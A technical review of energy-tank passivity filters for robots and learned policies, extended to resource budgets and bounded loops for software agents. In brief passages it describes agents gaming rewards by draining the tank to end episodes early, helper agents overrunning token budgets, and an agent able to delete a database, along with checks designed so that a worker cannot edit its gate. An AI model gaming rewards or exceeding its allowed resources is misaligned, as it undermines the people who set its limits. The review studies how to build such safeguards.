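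A push from outside adds kinetic energy that the motors did not supply, so Benzi and colleagues also meter the contact port. A push lowers the tank level, a collision that slows the arm raises it, and if the tank is already at its floor, a virtual damper absorbs the push. The method needs a measurement of the contact force but no model of the arm's masses. Benzi and colleagues had not yet proved that the arm stays safe while the limit changes. Their simulation only raised the limit and did not test the harder case, in which the limit drops to 1.6 J when the arm already carries 2.5 J.

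The simulated arm moved faster than the specification's speed limit for much of the run. Later it had to move slower than the limit, because its posture and the motion of its joints had already used up the allowed energy. Benzi and colleagues conclude that a speed limit can be too strict at one moment and too lax at another.

Some of the extra speed seems to come from a mismatch between the limits they compare. For the chest, they list a force of 140 N and a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, which gives an energy of 0.39 J. Their energy limit of 1.6 J corresponds to 280 N, the doubled limit for brief impacts, but their speed limit of 0.29 m/s corresponds to 140 N. To put 1.6 J into a 40 kg chest at that speed, the robot would need an effective mass of several hundred kilograms. If both limits used 280 N, the permitted speed would be 0.58 m/s.

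Zanella and colleagues object instead that limiting the robot's whole kinetic energy to what the tissue can absorb amounts to assuming that the body part cannot move. A person who is free to recoil absorbs only part of the energy, so the limit is stricter than it needs to be. For a 12 kg robot and a free chest, accounting for recoil would raise the limit from 1.6 J to about 2.1 J. If the chest is against a wall, however, 1.6 J is too lax. The review recommends the lower force limits for sustained contact in that case, and a 1.6 J impact would press on the chest with about 280 N, twice the permitted force.

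The review's main conclusion is that safe limits depend heavily on context. For one common robot arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average permitted speed of 1.55 m/s for a brief impact with the chest and 0.22 m/s for one with the face. A robot that cannot detect which body part it might hit, or whether the person can recoil, has to stay at about 0.10 m/s, the limit for a trapped face. Halving the contact area also halves the permitted speed. A tank can enforce any of these limits, but a camera or a person has to supply the information that determines which one applies. The review also notes that current standards contain little about prolonged contact, such as carrying a load together.

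### Surroundings with energy of their own

The theorem assumes that whatever the robot touches is passive. Suppose an arm with a 1 J tank presses the start button of a factory hoist with a force of 3 N over 5 mm, which takes 0.015 J. The hoist then draws kilowatts from the mains, but none of that power passes through the robot's hand, so the tank correctly records only 0.015 J and almost all of the budget remains.

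Passive surroundings can cause the same trouble. If a latch holds a 100 kg weight two metres above the floor, releasing the latch might take a tenth of a joule, and the falling weight then gains about 2,000 J. The weight is passive, since it can only give up energy it already had. The theorem still holds, because the robot and the weight together never have more energy than they started with, but that starting energy includes 2,000 J that the tank's budget leaves out. The budget limits only the work the robot itself does, and a small amount of work can release far more energy stored in the surroundings.

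Engineers have a partial answer for active partners that push directly on the robot. Califano and colleagues describe the energy a system dissipates as a passivity margin. If damping resists the robot's hand with 20 N for each metre per second of speed, it removes 5 W at half a metre per second. A person can then supply up to 5 W at that speed without increasing the total energy. If the person supplies a steady 8 W, the arm speeds up to 0.63 m/s, where the damping also removes 8 W. The margin shrinks when the tank recycles the damping energy. If 80% goes back into the tank, only 1 W of the 5 W is lost. Damping cannot offset the hoist's power, because that power never reaches the arm.

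Another approach sets aside a separate budget for the partner. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) splits the force controller's tank into two chambers. One supplies the task, the other absorbs energy from non-passive interaction, and a valve transfers energy from the first to the second. When either chamber runs low, the force control fades out while the spring-like control stays on. The designer has to choose how readily the valve responds, because a more sensitive setting reacts sooner to an active partner but keeps the force less steady under disturbances.

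Saqib and colleagues handle pushes without a tank. Their controller, tested on the humanoid robot TALOS, weakens its virtual springs as the total energy nears a limit and adds damping as the kinetic energy rises, so that a push does not make the arm move too fast. They warn that too much damping would make it hard for a trapped person to push the robot away. Damping that protects against someone pushing the robot can therefore make a clamping accident worse.

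### Tasks that need refills

If a walking robot uses 100 W, a 5 J tank lasts a twentieth of a second. To keep walking, the robot needs a supervising program to refill the tank, and the robot is then no longer passive. The controller still can never use more energy than the tank held at the start plus whatever the supervisor has added and the tank has recovered.

How useful that limit is depends on the supervisor's rule. A supervisor that adds at most 100 J per second allows up to 360,005 J in an hour, not counting recovered energy. If the tank also has a low ceiling, the policy can never spend much more than 100 J in any one second. A supervisor that refills the tank whenever it runs dry sets no limit. An engineer can inspect a fixed rule, but if the supervisor is itself a learned policy, the original problem applies to the supervisor too. Califano and colleagues add that complex tasks need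 a refill rule designed case by case, and they ask whether the tank framework is worth keeping for such tasks.

Repeated motion does not in itself require refilling the energy tank, since a frictionless pendulum would swing forever on its initial energy. In *Passive Energy-based Control via Energy Tanks and Release Valve*, Garofalo and Ott use a tank with a release valve to produce periodic motion while keeping the robot passive. But a finite tank cannot indefinitely replace the energy lost to friction and footstep impacts, so a robot that walks all day still needs an outside supply.

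Califano and colleagues also argue that some designs are circular. Engineers start with a passive controller and add a safety routine that limits its energy and power. The controller is then no longer passive, so they put a tank around the routine to restore passivity. Califano and colleagues ask why a command that is already safe should be made passive.

One reply is that passivity prevents instability even against objects that the designers of a safety routine didn't think of. This reply is stronger for a learned policy, because nobody has shown that its commands are safe. The objection still applies when the tank overrides the safety routine. Lifting a 5 kg arm 10 cm off a trapped hand takes about 5 J, and an empty tank would block the lift. A designer can reserve energy for such moves, or exempt them from the tank and give up the proof while they last. Califano and colleagues would rather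 use tanks to measure energy and power than insist on passivity in every task.

### Control barrier functions and the energy balance

A control barrier function can enforce limits that a tank cannot express, such as keeping the arm out of a certain area. Because its filter alters the controller's commands, it also changes how much energy the motors deliver. Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, derive a formula for this extra power. In the simplest case, a frictionless system has energy $H$ and the filter has to keep it below $c$. Whenever $H$ is above $c$, the filter makes it fall at the rate

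$$\dot H=-\gamma\,(H-c),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the filter acts. With a limit of 10 J, an actual energy of 12 J and $\gamma$ equal to 1 per second, the filter removes 2 W. If the filter instead has to keep the energy above 10 J and the system has only 8 J, it adds 2 W.

In a simulation of this second kind of barrier on a double pendulum with friction, the pendulum settled into a repeating motion after the filter came on. The filter replaced the energy lost to friction, much as a walking robot's motors do, so a safety filter can be a source of energy. Barriers that cap kinetic energy only remove energy, even if the cap varies with position, so they keep a passive controller passive. Other barriers don't guarantee this. For example, a filter that pushes an arm out of a forbidden area may have to do work on the arm.

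The order of the layers therefore matters. If the tank comes before the filter, it does not count the filter's work, and the passivity proof fails. Placing it after the filter means that an empty tank can block the command that would have kept the arm out of the forbidden area. A designer can put both conditions into one calculation, but sometimes no command satisfies both, and one has to take priority. In an early combination of the two methods, *Constrained Control for Optimal Collaborative*, Benzi and Secchi (2020) used a tank for stable contact and barrier functions for safety in a changing workspace.

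Michel and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Beatrice Capelli, Cristian Secchi and Lorenzo Sabattini that applies a barrier function to the tank level itself. The permitted outflow is proportional to the energy left above the floor, so it falls gradually instead of cutting off. If the constant is 2 per second, the controller can draw 2 W when 1 J is left and 0.2 W when 0.1 J is left. Michel and colleagues added a power cap. When they let a tank run out during a task, peak power was about twice as high with an ordinary on-off tank as with theirs.

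Zanella and colleagues also used their tank to keep an arm's kinetic energy below 0.5 J. At each step, the program capped power at the amount that would bring the arm exactly to that limit. The kinetic energy stayed below 0.5 J, but the power briefly exceeded its cap a few times because their barrier method assumes a constant cap. They add that this kind of tank cannot strictly enforce chosen upper limits on both energy and power at the same time, which makes it harder to verify that a robot complies with ISO/TS 15066.

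## Experiments with learned robot controllers

The proof shows that an energy tank limits the work a controller can do, whatever network computes the commands. It doesn't show whether a trained policy can still do its task within a budget, whether a policy can learn to stay within the budget without the tank enforcing it, or how large the budget should be. Zanella and colleagues began studying these questions in 2023 with two simulated tasks. Later groups used physical robots and much larger networks.

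### A tank around a finished policy

In the first task, a simulated seven-joint arm opens a door by turning its handle, and the door's position changes each episode. Zanella and colleagues used, without changes, a policy that other researchers had trained and published online. They filled the tank to the policy's task energy, which is the most energy it had used in any of 100 episodes without a tank. They then disturbed the arm with an outside force chosen to be strong enough to empty the tank.

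The energy tank stopped the disturbed arm from using more energy than the budget allowed. Without it, the arm kept using energy until the episode ended.

The experiment is a weak test of the tank as an alarm because Zanella and colleagues picked a force that they knew would trigger it. A good alarm would also stay silent during small disturbances that the policy can handle, which they did not measure. They report the energy used, but not how often the disturbed robot still opened the door.

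### Training with the tank in place

Adding a tank after training doesn't change how wasteful the policy is. Zanella and colleagues made the tank part of training in their second task, in which a motor had to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. They trained agents with and without a tank, using five random seeds for each. The tank started with the most energy that the agent trained without one had used in 100 episodes.

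Both kinds of agent reached the same average return of almost 2,500. The maximum was 2,500, since each round of training had 2,500 steps and a step earned at most 1 point. The agents with a tank learned more slowly, because an empty tank cut their exploration short. After training, they held the rod as accurately as the agents without a tank, moved it more smoothly and used less energy.

During training, the agents without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy as those with one. This is mostly because an episode ended when the tank was empty, which limited how much energy an agent could use, however badly it behaved. The agents with a tank also used less energy after training, which is better evidence that they had learned to save energy, because the tank held enough for the more wasteful way of doing the task.

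A practical drawback of the method is that Zanella and colleagues had to train an agent without a tank before they could choose the tank's starting level. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would mean doing the training run that the tank is supposed to make safe.

### The hidden tank level and the Markov property

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An energy tank breaks this property if the policy's input does not include the tank's level.

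Suppose the rod is halfway up and the policy requests a torque of 1 N·m. If the tank has energy, the motor applies the torque and the rod keeps rising. If the tank is empty, the motor does nothing and the rod falls. The policy's input is the same in both cases, because it includes only the rod's angle and speed. It omits the tank level, which depends on everything the motor has done since the episode began. Because of this omission, the usual proofs that the algorithm finds the best policy no longer apply.

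Zanella and colleagues describe two remedies. A designer can add the tank level to the state, as *Sauté RL* does with its safety budget, although the algorithm may then need retuning. The designer can instead end the episode as soon as the tank is empty, so that the agent never encounters a motor that doesn't respond to its commands. They ended episodes early for the rod. On a physical robot, this would mean braking the joints.

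Ending episodes early doesn't seem to restore the Markov property completely. Whether the next action will end the episode still depends on the hidden energy level, so two states that look identical can have different expected returns. This did little harm in the rod task, perhaps because a trained agent rarely came close to the limit.

Early endings also give the agent an incentive to empty the tank. Suppose it loses 1 point for every step until the rod is upright, and a good swing takes 200 steps. A successful agent then scores −200, while one that thrashes about and empties the tank in 10 steps scores −10, so training would favour thrashing. Zanella and colleagues therefore require non-negative rewards. In their task every step earned between 0 and 1 point, so an agent that drained its tank lost the points it could still have earned.

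This rule suits tasks such as balancing, where the agent should keep going for as long as possible. It works less well for tasks that end with success, such as escaping a maze, because an agent that earns points for every step has a reason to stay inside.

### Finding the way out of a maze by touch

Zhang and colleagues chose such a task, in which a robot arm has to move its hand through a maze without a camera, using only the hand's position and the forces and torques on it. The policy chooses small movements and the stiffness, from 300 to 1,000 N per metre, of the virtual spring that produces them. It loses points for hard collisions and in proportion to the hand's distance from the exit, and gains 1,000 points for getting out.

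Some policies trained with no energy limits and others with a budget, and some of the budgeted policies also had a flow limit. All policies had a 40 N limit on contact force. An episode ended when the robot broke any limit that applied. A second network, the safety critic, learned to predict violations, and a recovery policy took over when the predicted risk was high. The critic was first trained on 40,000 recorded steps, which included 1,363 violations. The passivity filter stayed off during training because it would have corrected wasteful commands before the agent could experience their consequences.

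This design penalizes the agent at almost every step and can end episodes early, a combination that Zanella and colleagues warn against. The recovery policy and the bonus for reaching the exit both counteract the incentive to drain the tank, but Zhang and colleagues do not examine whether any agent drained it anyway. They also left the tank level out of the policy's input to keep the input small.

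After training, they tested three agents from each set-up for 100 simulated episodes each, still without the filter:

| Energy limits in training and test | Success | Force violations | Empty tank | Flow violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | not checked | not checked |
| 8 J | 99.3% | 2 | 0 | not checked |
| 4 J | 91.3% | 0 | 26 | not checked |
| 8 J and 0.7 W | 62% | 0 | 7 | 0 |

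The success rates are not directly comparable, because each group faced only the limits it had trained with. The agents with a perfect success rate had no check on their energy use. The 4 J agents emptied the tank in 26 of 300 episodes, even though they had trained to stay within their budget.

The 62% success rate is hard to interpret. Energy violations caused only seven of the 114 failures, so in most of the others the robot presumably did not find the exit in time. The three agents' success rates had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so at least one agent failed in most of its episodes. A flow limit may make training unreliable, but three agents are too few to measure by how much. Zhang and colleagues also describe the agents in one place as the best performers and in another as randomly selected. If they were the best, all four success rates are higher than a typical agent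 would achieve.

### The same policies with a filter

Zhang and colleagues then gave every policy the same energy limit (6 J) and flow limit (0.5 W), and ran each one with and without the filter. Without the filter, the policy trained with no energy limits did worst, because it consistently exceeded the flow limit. The same kind of policy had just scored 100%. Its behaviour hadn't worsened, but exceeding the flow limit now counted as a failure.

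With the filter on, no policy broke an energy limit, and the only remaining violations were two cases of excessive force. The success rate rose for every policy, partly because violations count as failures and the filter prevented most of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learned policy is not reliably passive without a filter. Most of the unfiltered violations they describe were of the flow limit, which an ideal tank does not need to be passive, but the 26 empty tanks do support their conclusion.

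Training with a budget still had a benefit. When all the policies ran with the filter, the one trained without limits used up its energy fastest and the 4 J policy used it most slowly. The 4 J policy took longer to finish than the policy trained without limits, but the 8 J policy finished slightly sooner on average, so it did not save energy simply by moving slowly.

On a physical arm, each policy had three runs with the filter on. The three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine runs. The policy trained without limits failed once, when it pressed too hard against the maze at a turn. The tank could not prevent this, since a push without movement uses almost no energy.

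Twelve runs are too few to establish that training with a budget prevents such failures. If one run was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a 25% chance that it would be one of the three trained without a budget. And a policy that fails 30% of the time has about a one in three chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### Evidence from a cart and pole

In *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*, Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026) agree that constrained training alone cannot guarantee passivity. They trained a policy to bring a pole upright by moving the cart it is hinged to, and used the tank level both as an input to the policy and as a constraint.

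They give two reasons why the guarantee fails. The training algorithm enforces the constraint only through a penalty with an adjustable weight, and solving that substitute problem does not ensure that the policy meets the original constraint. The network also learns about energy only in the situations it meets during training. Differences between the simulator and the real machine weaken the guarantee further. They therefore kept a tank between the policy and the motor after training.

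Unlike Zanella and colleagues, Piccinelli and colleagues found no significant difference in energy use during training between agents trained with and without the energy constraint. Their tank did not cut off the motor or end the episode during training, which supports the view that the cutoff produced most of the fifty-fold difference in the rod task. After training, their best constrained agent used the least energy in simulation, but this advantage disappeared on the physical cart, where every controller used the whole budget.

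The energy budget was 312 J, based on the energy use of a conventional controller. Raising the 80 g pole from hanging to upright takes only about 0.17 J. Overcoming friction in the cart takes much more, but a budget more than 1,800 times the useful work still allows a lot of unwanted motion.

In the most informative test, someone repeatedly knocked the pole away from upright. The system recovered from small pushes, but after a large one the tank ran out of energy, the motor force dropped to zero and the pole swung freely. Piccinelli and colleagues count this as a safe failure, which is reasonable for a light pole but would not be for a robot holding a heavy load. The tank also counted only the energy used by the learned policy, not the energy used by the conventional controller that took over whenever the pole was nearly upright.

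Another line of research builds the energy rules into the structure of the learned controller. *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026) trains such a controller together with a model of the machine. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, the controlled system returns to its target from nearby states. An energy tank does not guarantee this, since a robot can stay within its budget without ever reaching its goal. But the controller must have the required structure from the start, so the method cannot be added to a network that has already been trained.

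### How PaCo-VLA shields a large network

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot commands. Such models can identify the object an instruction refers to, but they react slowly. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) describes a system built around one of these models. Images arrive ten times a second, but contact forces can change within milliseconds, so a sensible command may be out of date by the time the arm touches something.

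Cao and colleagues therefore don't let the network control the arm directly. It proposes which object to handle, which stage of the task comes next and how the arm should yield to contact. The last proposal consists of a virtual mass $M$, damping $D$ and stiffness $K$ for each of six directions, three for movement and three for rotation. A controller measures the contact force $F$ and moves the arm as if it were that mass on that spring:

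$$M\dot v+Dv+Kx=F .$$

Here $x$ is the displacement from a reference point and $v$ is the speed relative to it. If $M$, $D$ and $K$ are positive and constant, the virtual system is passive, but it can lose passivity if they change during contact. A stretched spring stores $\tfrac12Kx^2$, so doubling its stiffness doubles the stored energy, even though nobody has done work on the arm. Increasing the virtual mass while the arm is moving adds energy in the same way.

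A shield, which is a type of passivity filter, processes the proposals 250 times a second. It starts by clipping each value to a fixed range, for example 5 to 500 for damping. Then it limits how fast the mass can grow. A growing mass adds power $\tfrac12\dot Mv^2$ and damping removes $Dv^2$, so damping covers the growth if $2D\ge\dot M$. The shield requires this with a margin $d$:

$$2D_k-\frac{M_k-M_{k-1}}{\Delta t}\;\ge\;2d .$$

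The default margin is 2 and a step lasts 0.004 seconds. If the network's output would raise the mass from 1 kg to 3 kg in one step, the damping must be at least 252, and the shield raises it if it is lower. A jump to 10 kg would need damping of 1,127, which is outside the permitted range, so the shield sets the damping to 500 and limits the mass increase to just under 4 kg.

Finally, an energy tank pays for any increase in mass or stiffness. For each direction the charge is

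$$\tfrac12\,\Delta M\,\bar v^{\,2}+\tfrac12\,\Delta K\,\bar x^{\,2},$$

where $\bar v$ and $\bar x$ are upper bounds on speed and displacement, and decreases count as zero. The shield adds up the six charges and multiplies the total by a safety factor of 1.2. Energy lost to damping refills the tank up to a cap. If the tank cannot cover the charge, the shield applies only the part of the change that it can.

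Suppose the network outputs a command to raise the stiffness in one direction from 500 to 1,500 N per metre, and the displacement is at most 2 cm. This requires 0.2 J from the tank, or 0.24 J with the safety factor. If the tank is only 0.12 J above its floor, the shield makes half the change and sets the stiffness to 1,000 N per metre.

Other checks run alongside the energy rules. If a proposal is more than 0.3 seconds old or doesn't match the current task, the shield replaces it with a cautious one that adds damping and softens the spring. A separate monitor slows the arm when the sideways force reaches 15 N and stops it at 25 N.

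### The theorem and its error term

Let $S_k$ be the energy in the virtual mass and spring plus the energy in the tank. Cao and colleagues prove that

$$S_k-S_{k-1}\;\le\;F_k^{\top}v_k\,\Delta t+\varepsilon_k ,$$

regardless of where the proposals come from. The first term on the right is the energy that enters through contact. The second, $\varepsilon_k$, is a numerical error, because the program calculates the motion in steps.

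The theorem assumes that each of the six directions has its own values of $M$, $D$ and $K$, which stay constant during each step. It also assumes that speed and displacement stay within their assumed bounds, that the lowest permitted damping is at least $d$, and that a step without parameter changes satisfies the inequality, apart from the error. The proof therefore assumes that the virtual system is nearly passive when its parameters are fixed, and shows that it remains so when the network changes them.

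The error is added at every step, and the theorem sets no limit on its size. At 250 steps a second, an error of 0.0001 J per step, always in the same direction, would add up to 1.5 J in a minute. The guaranteed ceiling therefore rises the longer the robot works, unless the errors shrink or cancel out. The sampled theorem of Zanella and colleagues has no such error term, because the measurement of the motors' work is exact.

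Two further limits follow from the equations, although Cao and colleagues do not discuss them. The inequality applies to the virtual mass and spring, so it holds for the physical arm only to the extent that the arm follows the virtual motion. The displacement and speed are relative to a reference point, so the work done when the task moves that point does not seem to be deducted from the tank's energy. The filter of Zhang and colleagues has a similar gap once its tank is empty.

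### Results of the PaCo-VLA tests

Cao and colleagues first gave the shield 1,000 proposals designed to break the limit on mass growth. None of the shield's outputs broke the limit, but 50.5% did when they removed the projection that enforces it. The projection enforces the exact inequality that the test checks, so the first result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The 50.5% figure depends on how extreme the chosen proposals were.

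The simulated contact trials show that the robot's safety depended on the network, even though the energy guarantee doesn't. A trial counted as safe if the robot stayed within its force, torque and passivity limits throughout. When random proposals replaced the network's, only 79.2% of 144 trials were safe. The energy theorem also covers random proposals, so the 30 unsafe trials presumably involved too much force or torque.

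A robot can also be safe in this sense and still do the wrong thing. When the instruction named the wrong object or contradicted the task, every trial was safe and none succeeded. With the correct instruction and live images, 141 of 144 trials succeeded.

In a separate comparison of six controllers, with 192 simulated connector trials each, PaCo-VLA had the highest success rate and the lowest safety rate. It succeeded in 31.8% of trials, compared with 26.0% for a plain energy tank. Nine of its trials were unsafe, compared with one for the tank, giving safety rates of 95.3% and 99.5%.

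The experiments also included policies that command the arm directly, with and without a safety projection. For the vision-language-action model π0.5, the projection raised the share of safe trials from 87.5% to 95.8% and left the success rate at 26.4%. A safety projection therefore need not reduce success, although π0.5's success rate was already low and had little room to fall. On the same tasks, PaCo-VLA had a success rate of 73.6%, and all 144 of its trials were safe. PaCo-VLA's success rate ranged from 24% to 98% across the simulated tests, so its results are comparable only within a single test.

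Each of three controllers made 30 attempts to insert a connector with a physical arm. PaCo-VLA succeeded 27 times and the plain tank 18 times. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. A controller with the same kind of shield but without the network's information about the task succeeded 11 times, so the improvement seems to come from the network. None of the 90 trials exceeded the force limits, so the experiment found no difference in safety.

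In another physical task, PaCo-VLA plugged in an electric car's charging cable in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 of 30 for π0.5. Cao and colleagues did not report results for a plain energy tank on this task.

### What the studies establish together

The maze, cart and connector tests all support keeping the energy limit outside the network. Training with a budget can make a policy use less energy, but the 4 J maze policies still exceeded the budget they were trained with. A filter prevented such violations, even for policies trained without one. The two methods complement each other, because the filter intervenes less often when a policy uses less energy.

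The proofs provide most of the evidence for the filter's energy limit, and the experiments confirm that real programs can implement the filter. The experiments matter more for judging performance, but they provide little evidence about it. Each team tested its own method on one or a few tasks, and no two teams used the same task and limits. Zanella and colleagues used no physical robot, and Zhang and colleagues ran each policy only three times on one. Only Cao and colleagues ran enough physical trials to detect a moderate difference in success rates between controllers.

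None of these teams trained a policy to do as much damage as possible within its budget. The hostile proposals in the PaCo-VLA test targeted the energy rule, which the shield was certain to enforce. Training a policy to find the most harmful use of 5 J would better test how much protection the limit gives.

### Choosing the size of the budget

The studies chose their budgets in very different ways:

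| Study | Energy limit | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Zanella and colleagues | Task energy | Highest use in 100 simulated episodes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 to 10 J in training, 6 J afterwards | Preliminary trials |
| Piccinelli and colleagues | 312 J for the cart | Energy use of a conventional controller |
| Cao and colleagues | 10 J at the start, refilled up to 20 J | Fixed default |

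Only the first method limits the chance that the next normal run will exceed the budget. After 100 episodes, the limit is about 1%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes about 1,000 episodes, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a physical robot.

Energy budgets can also be set from human demonstrations. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, fit a simple energy model to recordings of people operating a robot arm. They calculate the largest rise in stored energy during each short stretch of movement and set the budget so that 90% of the stretches stay below it. They then compare this budget with the energy that a trained policy's actions would use, and lower the stiffness of the arm's controller to match. For example, if the policy would use twice the budget, they halve the stiffness.

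Before this adjustment, the trained policies used 1.37 to 2.11 times as much energy in simulation as the demonstrations. Afterwards, they used 0.93 to 1.26 times as much. For policies trained on 20 demonstrations per task, the average success rate rose from 78.5% to 87.9%. On a physical arm, one policy improved from 20 to 29 successes in 40 trials and another from 24 to 31. The person who judged the trials did not know which controller was running.

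These results suggest that a policy can use less energy without performing worse, up to a limit. When a different tuning method cut the stiffness to about a fifth, the first policy succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials.

Yang and colleagues set the stiffness once, before the robot starts, so nothing stops the policy from using more energy later. Their budget would also be too low to serve as an energy tank's cutoff, because a tenth of the stretches in the demonstrations exceeded it. A designer could use the same demonstrations to set a higher budget, but people and trained policies may need different amounts of energy for the same task.

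### What happens when a tank runs low

A well-chosen budget rarely runs out, so most of these experiments show little about how a robot behaves with an almost empty tank. Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, tested this behavior on a physical arm with a hand-designed controller. Their tank could hold 1 J and stored energy that the controller's damping had removed.

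The tank already held energy when the controller was switched on, so the virtual spring came on at full strength and the arm moved off quickly. Later, a person pulled on the arm until the tank was empty. The spring then switched on and off at high frequency, probably because each small refill was enough to reactivate it. A larger tank would reduce this switching but allow bigger jumps. The arm's effective mass at its hand is 5 kg, so even 1 J is enough to move it at 0.6 m/s.

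Mühlbauer and colleagues also report that the tank violated passivity by 1.17 J in an impact test, compared with about 0.015 J for their own method and 1.75 J with no protection. This is consistent with the tank theorem, because their definition leaves out the energy stored in the tank and so counts energy the tank was allowed to release as a violation. They have a patent pending on their method. The chatter is a problem under either definition, and a learned policy behind the same switch would probably cause it too. The tank of Zanella and colleagues avoids chatter by never refilling, so once the motors are off they stay off.

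## Formal guarantees for budgets on software agents

The accounting behind an energy tank works in any unit, including joules, dollars and calls to a web service. A program can give a software agent a starting balance, subtract a charge for each action and block any action whose charge exceeds what is left. If no charge is negative and the check comes before the action, the total charged can never exceed the starting balance.

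It is harder to determine how much harm an agent can do within that total. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists money, time, computation and risk as possible budget units. It also argues that ordinary operating-system limits act too late for agents, because they stop a process only after it has exceeded its allowance. By then, an agent may have spent the money or done something irreversible.

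### Agent Contracts and delegated budgets

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, define a contract with seven parts:

$$C=(I,O,S,R,T,\Phi,\Psi).$$

In order, these are the inputs the agent accepts, the outputs it must produce, the tools and skills it may use, its resource limits, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract. The resource limits $R$ form a vector with one budget per resource. An agent might have 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 50 calls to outside services and $5 for other costs. If $c_i(t)$ is the amount of resource $i$ used by time $t$ and $b_i$ is its budget, the contract requires

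$$c_i(t)\le b_i\quad\text{for every } i .$$

Running out of any one resource ends the contract, so an agent cannot make up for a spent dollar budget with unused tokens.

Agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents, and without a further rule each helper could receive the full allowance again. Ye and Tan therefore require that the budgets a parent agent hands out add up to no more than its own, a rule they call a conservation law. A parent with 100,000 tokens could keep 10,000 in reserve and give 30,000 to each of three helpers. A helper can divide its 30,000 among helpers of its own under the same rule, so the total allowance at any level never exceeds 100,000. If a helper finishes early, its unused tokens return to a shared pool.

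Ye and Tan also state the law for consumption, under which all the agents together use no more than the parent's budget. This version also requires every helper to stay within its share. The monitor cannot ensure this for tokens, because a call's token count is available only after the call ends. Ye and Tan acknowledge that a single large call can exceed the budget and that the monitor can only block later calls. In one of their trials, a helper with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

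A robot can overdraw its energy tank by one control interval for the same reason, but delegation makes the excess larger. If one call can use up to $m$ tokens, each of $n$ helpers can start a last call with almost no allowance left, and together they can exceed their allowances by nearly $nm$ tokens. With calls of up to 16,000 tokens, the three helpers above could use almost 138,000 tokens, far more than the parent's reserve can cover.

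A designer can close this gap by capping the length of each reply and reserving, before each call, the most tokens that the call could use. Any unused tokens return to the budget afterwards. An agent with 5,000 tokens left therefore cannot start a call that might take 16,000. Ye and Tan mention capping replies as a way to limit costs approximately, but their monitor does not reserve tokens before each call.

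### Worst cases that an owner can read before a run

Agents often repeat a task until the result passes a check. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a bounded loop as a worker that attempts the task, a gate that checks the result, and a budget of $m$ attempts. The worker cannot edit the gate's code, and the gate ignores the worker's report of success. The loop stops when the gate passes a result or the worker has made $m$ attempts.

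Their first termination theorem states that the loop ends after at most $m$ attempts, provided that each attempt and check ends. The proof uses a counter that rises by one with each attempt and never falls.

Larger jobs link several loops, and a failure late in the job can send work back to an earlier loop. Such a repair restores the attempts of the loops that have to run again, so counting attempts no longer proves that the job ends. Bhardwaj and colleagues add a single limit $R$ on the number of repairs in the whole run, which nothing restores. If loop $v$ may make $m_v$ attempts per round, the total number of attempts $A$ satisfies

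$$A\le (R+1)\sum_v m_v .$$

A run with $R$ repairs has at most $R+1$ rounds, and no round can use more than the sum of the individual limits. For example, three loops with limits of 10, 5 and 5 attempts and two permitted repairs can make at most 60 attempts. The theorem excludes runs that are waiting for a person's approval, because the length of the wait is unpredictable.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the repair limit has to be global, because two loops with separate limits could send work back to each other forever. That happens only if a repair also restores the repair limits. Separate limits that nothing restores would also run out, although the bound would be different.

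Every number in the formula is in the configuration file, so an owner can calculate the maximum number of attempts before authorising the run. To convert that into a maximum cost, the owner also needs a limit on the cost of each attempt. If no attempt can cost more than $0.50, 60 attempts cost at most $30.

A single loop also has a limit on elapsed time. If the owner allows $W$ seconds and the gate can take up to $G$ seconds, the run lasts at most $W+G$ seconds. The gate's time is added because a check that is cut short gives no verdict. Part of $W$ can be set aside for a handoff note, so with a ten-minute limit and one minute set aside, work stops after nine minutes. In the released software, the gate's limit equals the limit for the whole run, so this run could take up to twenty minutes.

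The program did not always match the proof. An earlier version checked the time limit only between attempts, so one attempt in a loop limited to 120 seconds ran for more than 300. Another theorem in the paper concerned a tamper-evident log, which the software did not write for four releases. For every limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

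A limit on attempts or time bounds how long an agent can work but not how much damage it can do, since it can delete a database on its first attempt.

### Charging for loss that nobody can recover

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) bases the charge on residual loss, the harm left after every available refund, repair or reversal. Nobody knows this loss exactly in advance, so the charge is a high percentile of its estimated distribution.

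The paper's example is a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. A price alert then gives every agent a reason to buy at once. If each agent places a $50,000 order, the orders total $2.5 million, even though no agent has exceeded its limit.

Under the proposed scheme, each purchase goes through these steps:

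1. A pricing service outside the agent sets the charge. In the example, it is 52% of the order's value, which is the 95th percentile of the share the company would lose.
2. The program checks the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. In each account, the charges already reserved or committed plus the new one must not exceed the budget.
3. If every account has room, the program reserves the charge in all of them. Otherwise it denies the purchase or refers it to a person.
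4. When the purchase goes through, the program marks the reserved charge as committed. If the agent cancels, the program releases the charge.

The program performs the checks and the reservation as one indivisible operation. Otherwise two agents could both find room for one more order and both place it. An order of $50,000 has a charge of $26,000, so nine such orders fit within $250,000 and the program stops the tenth.

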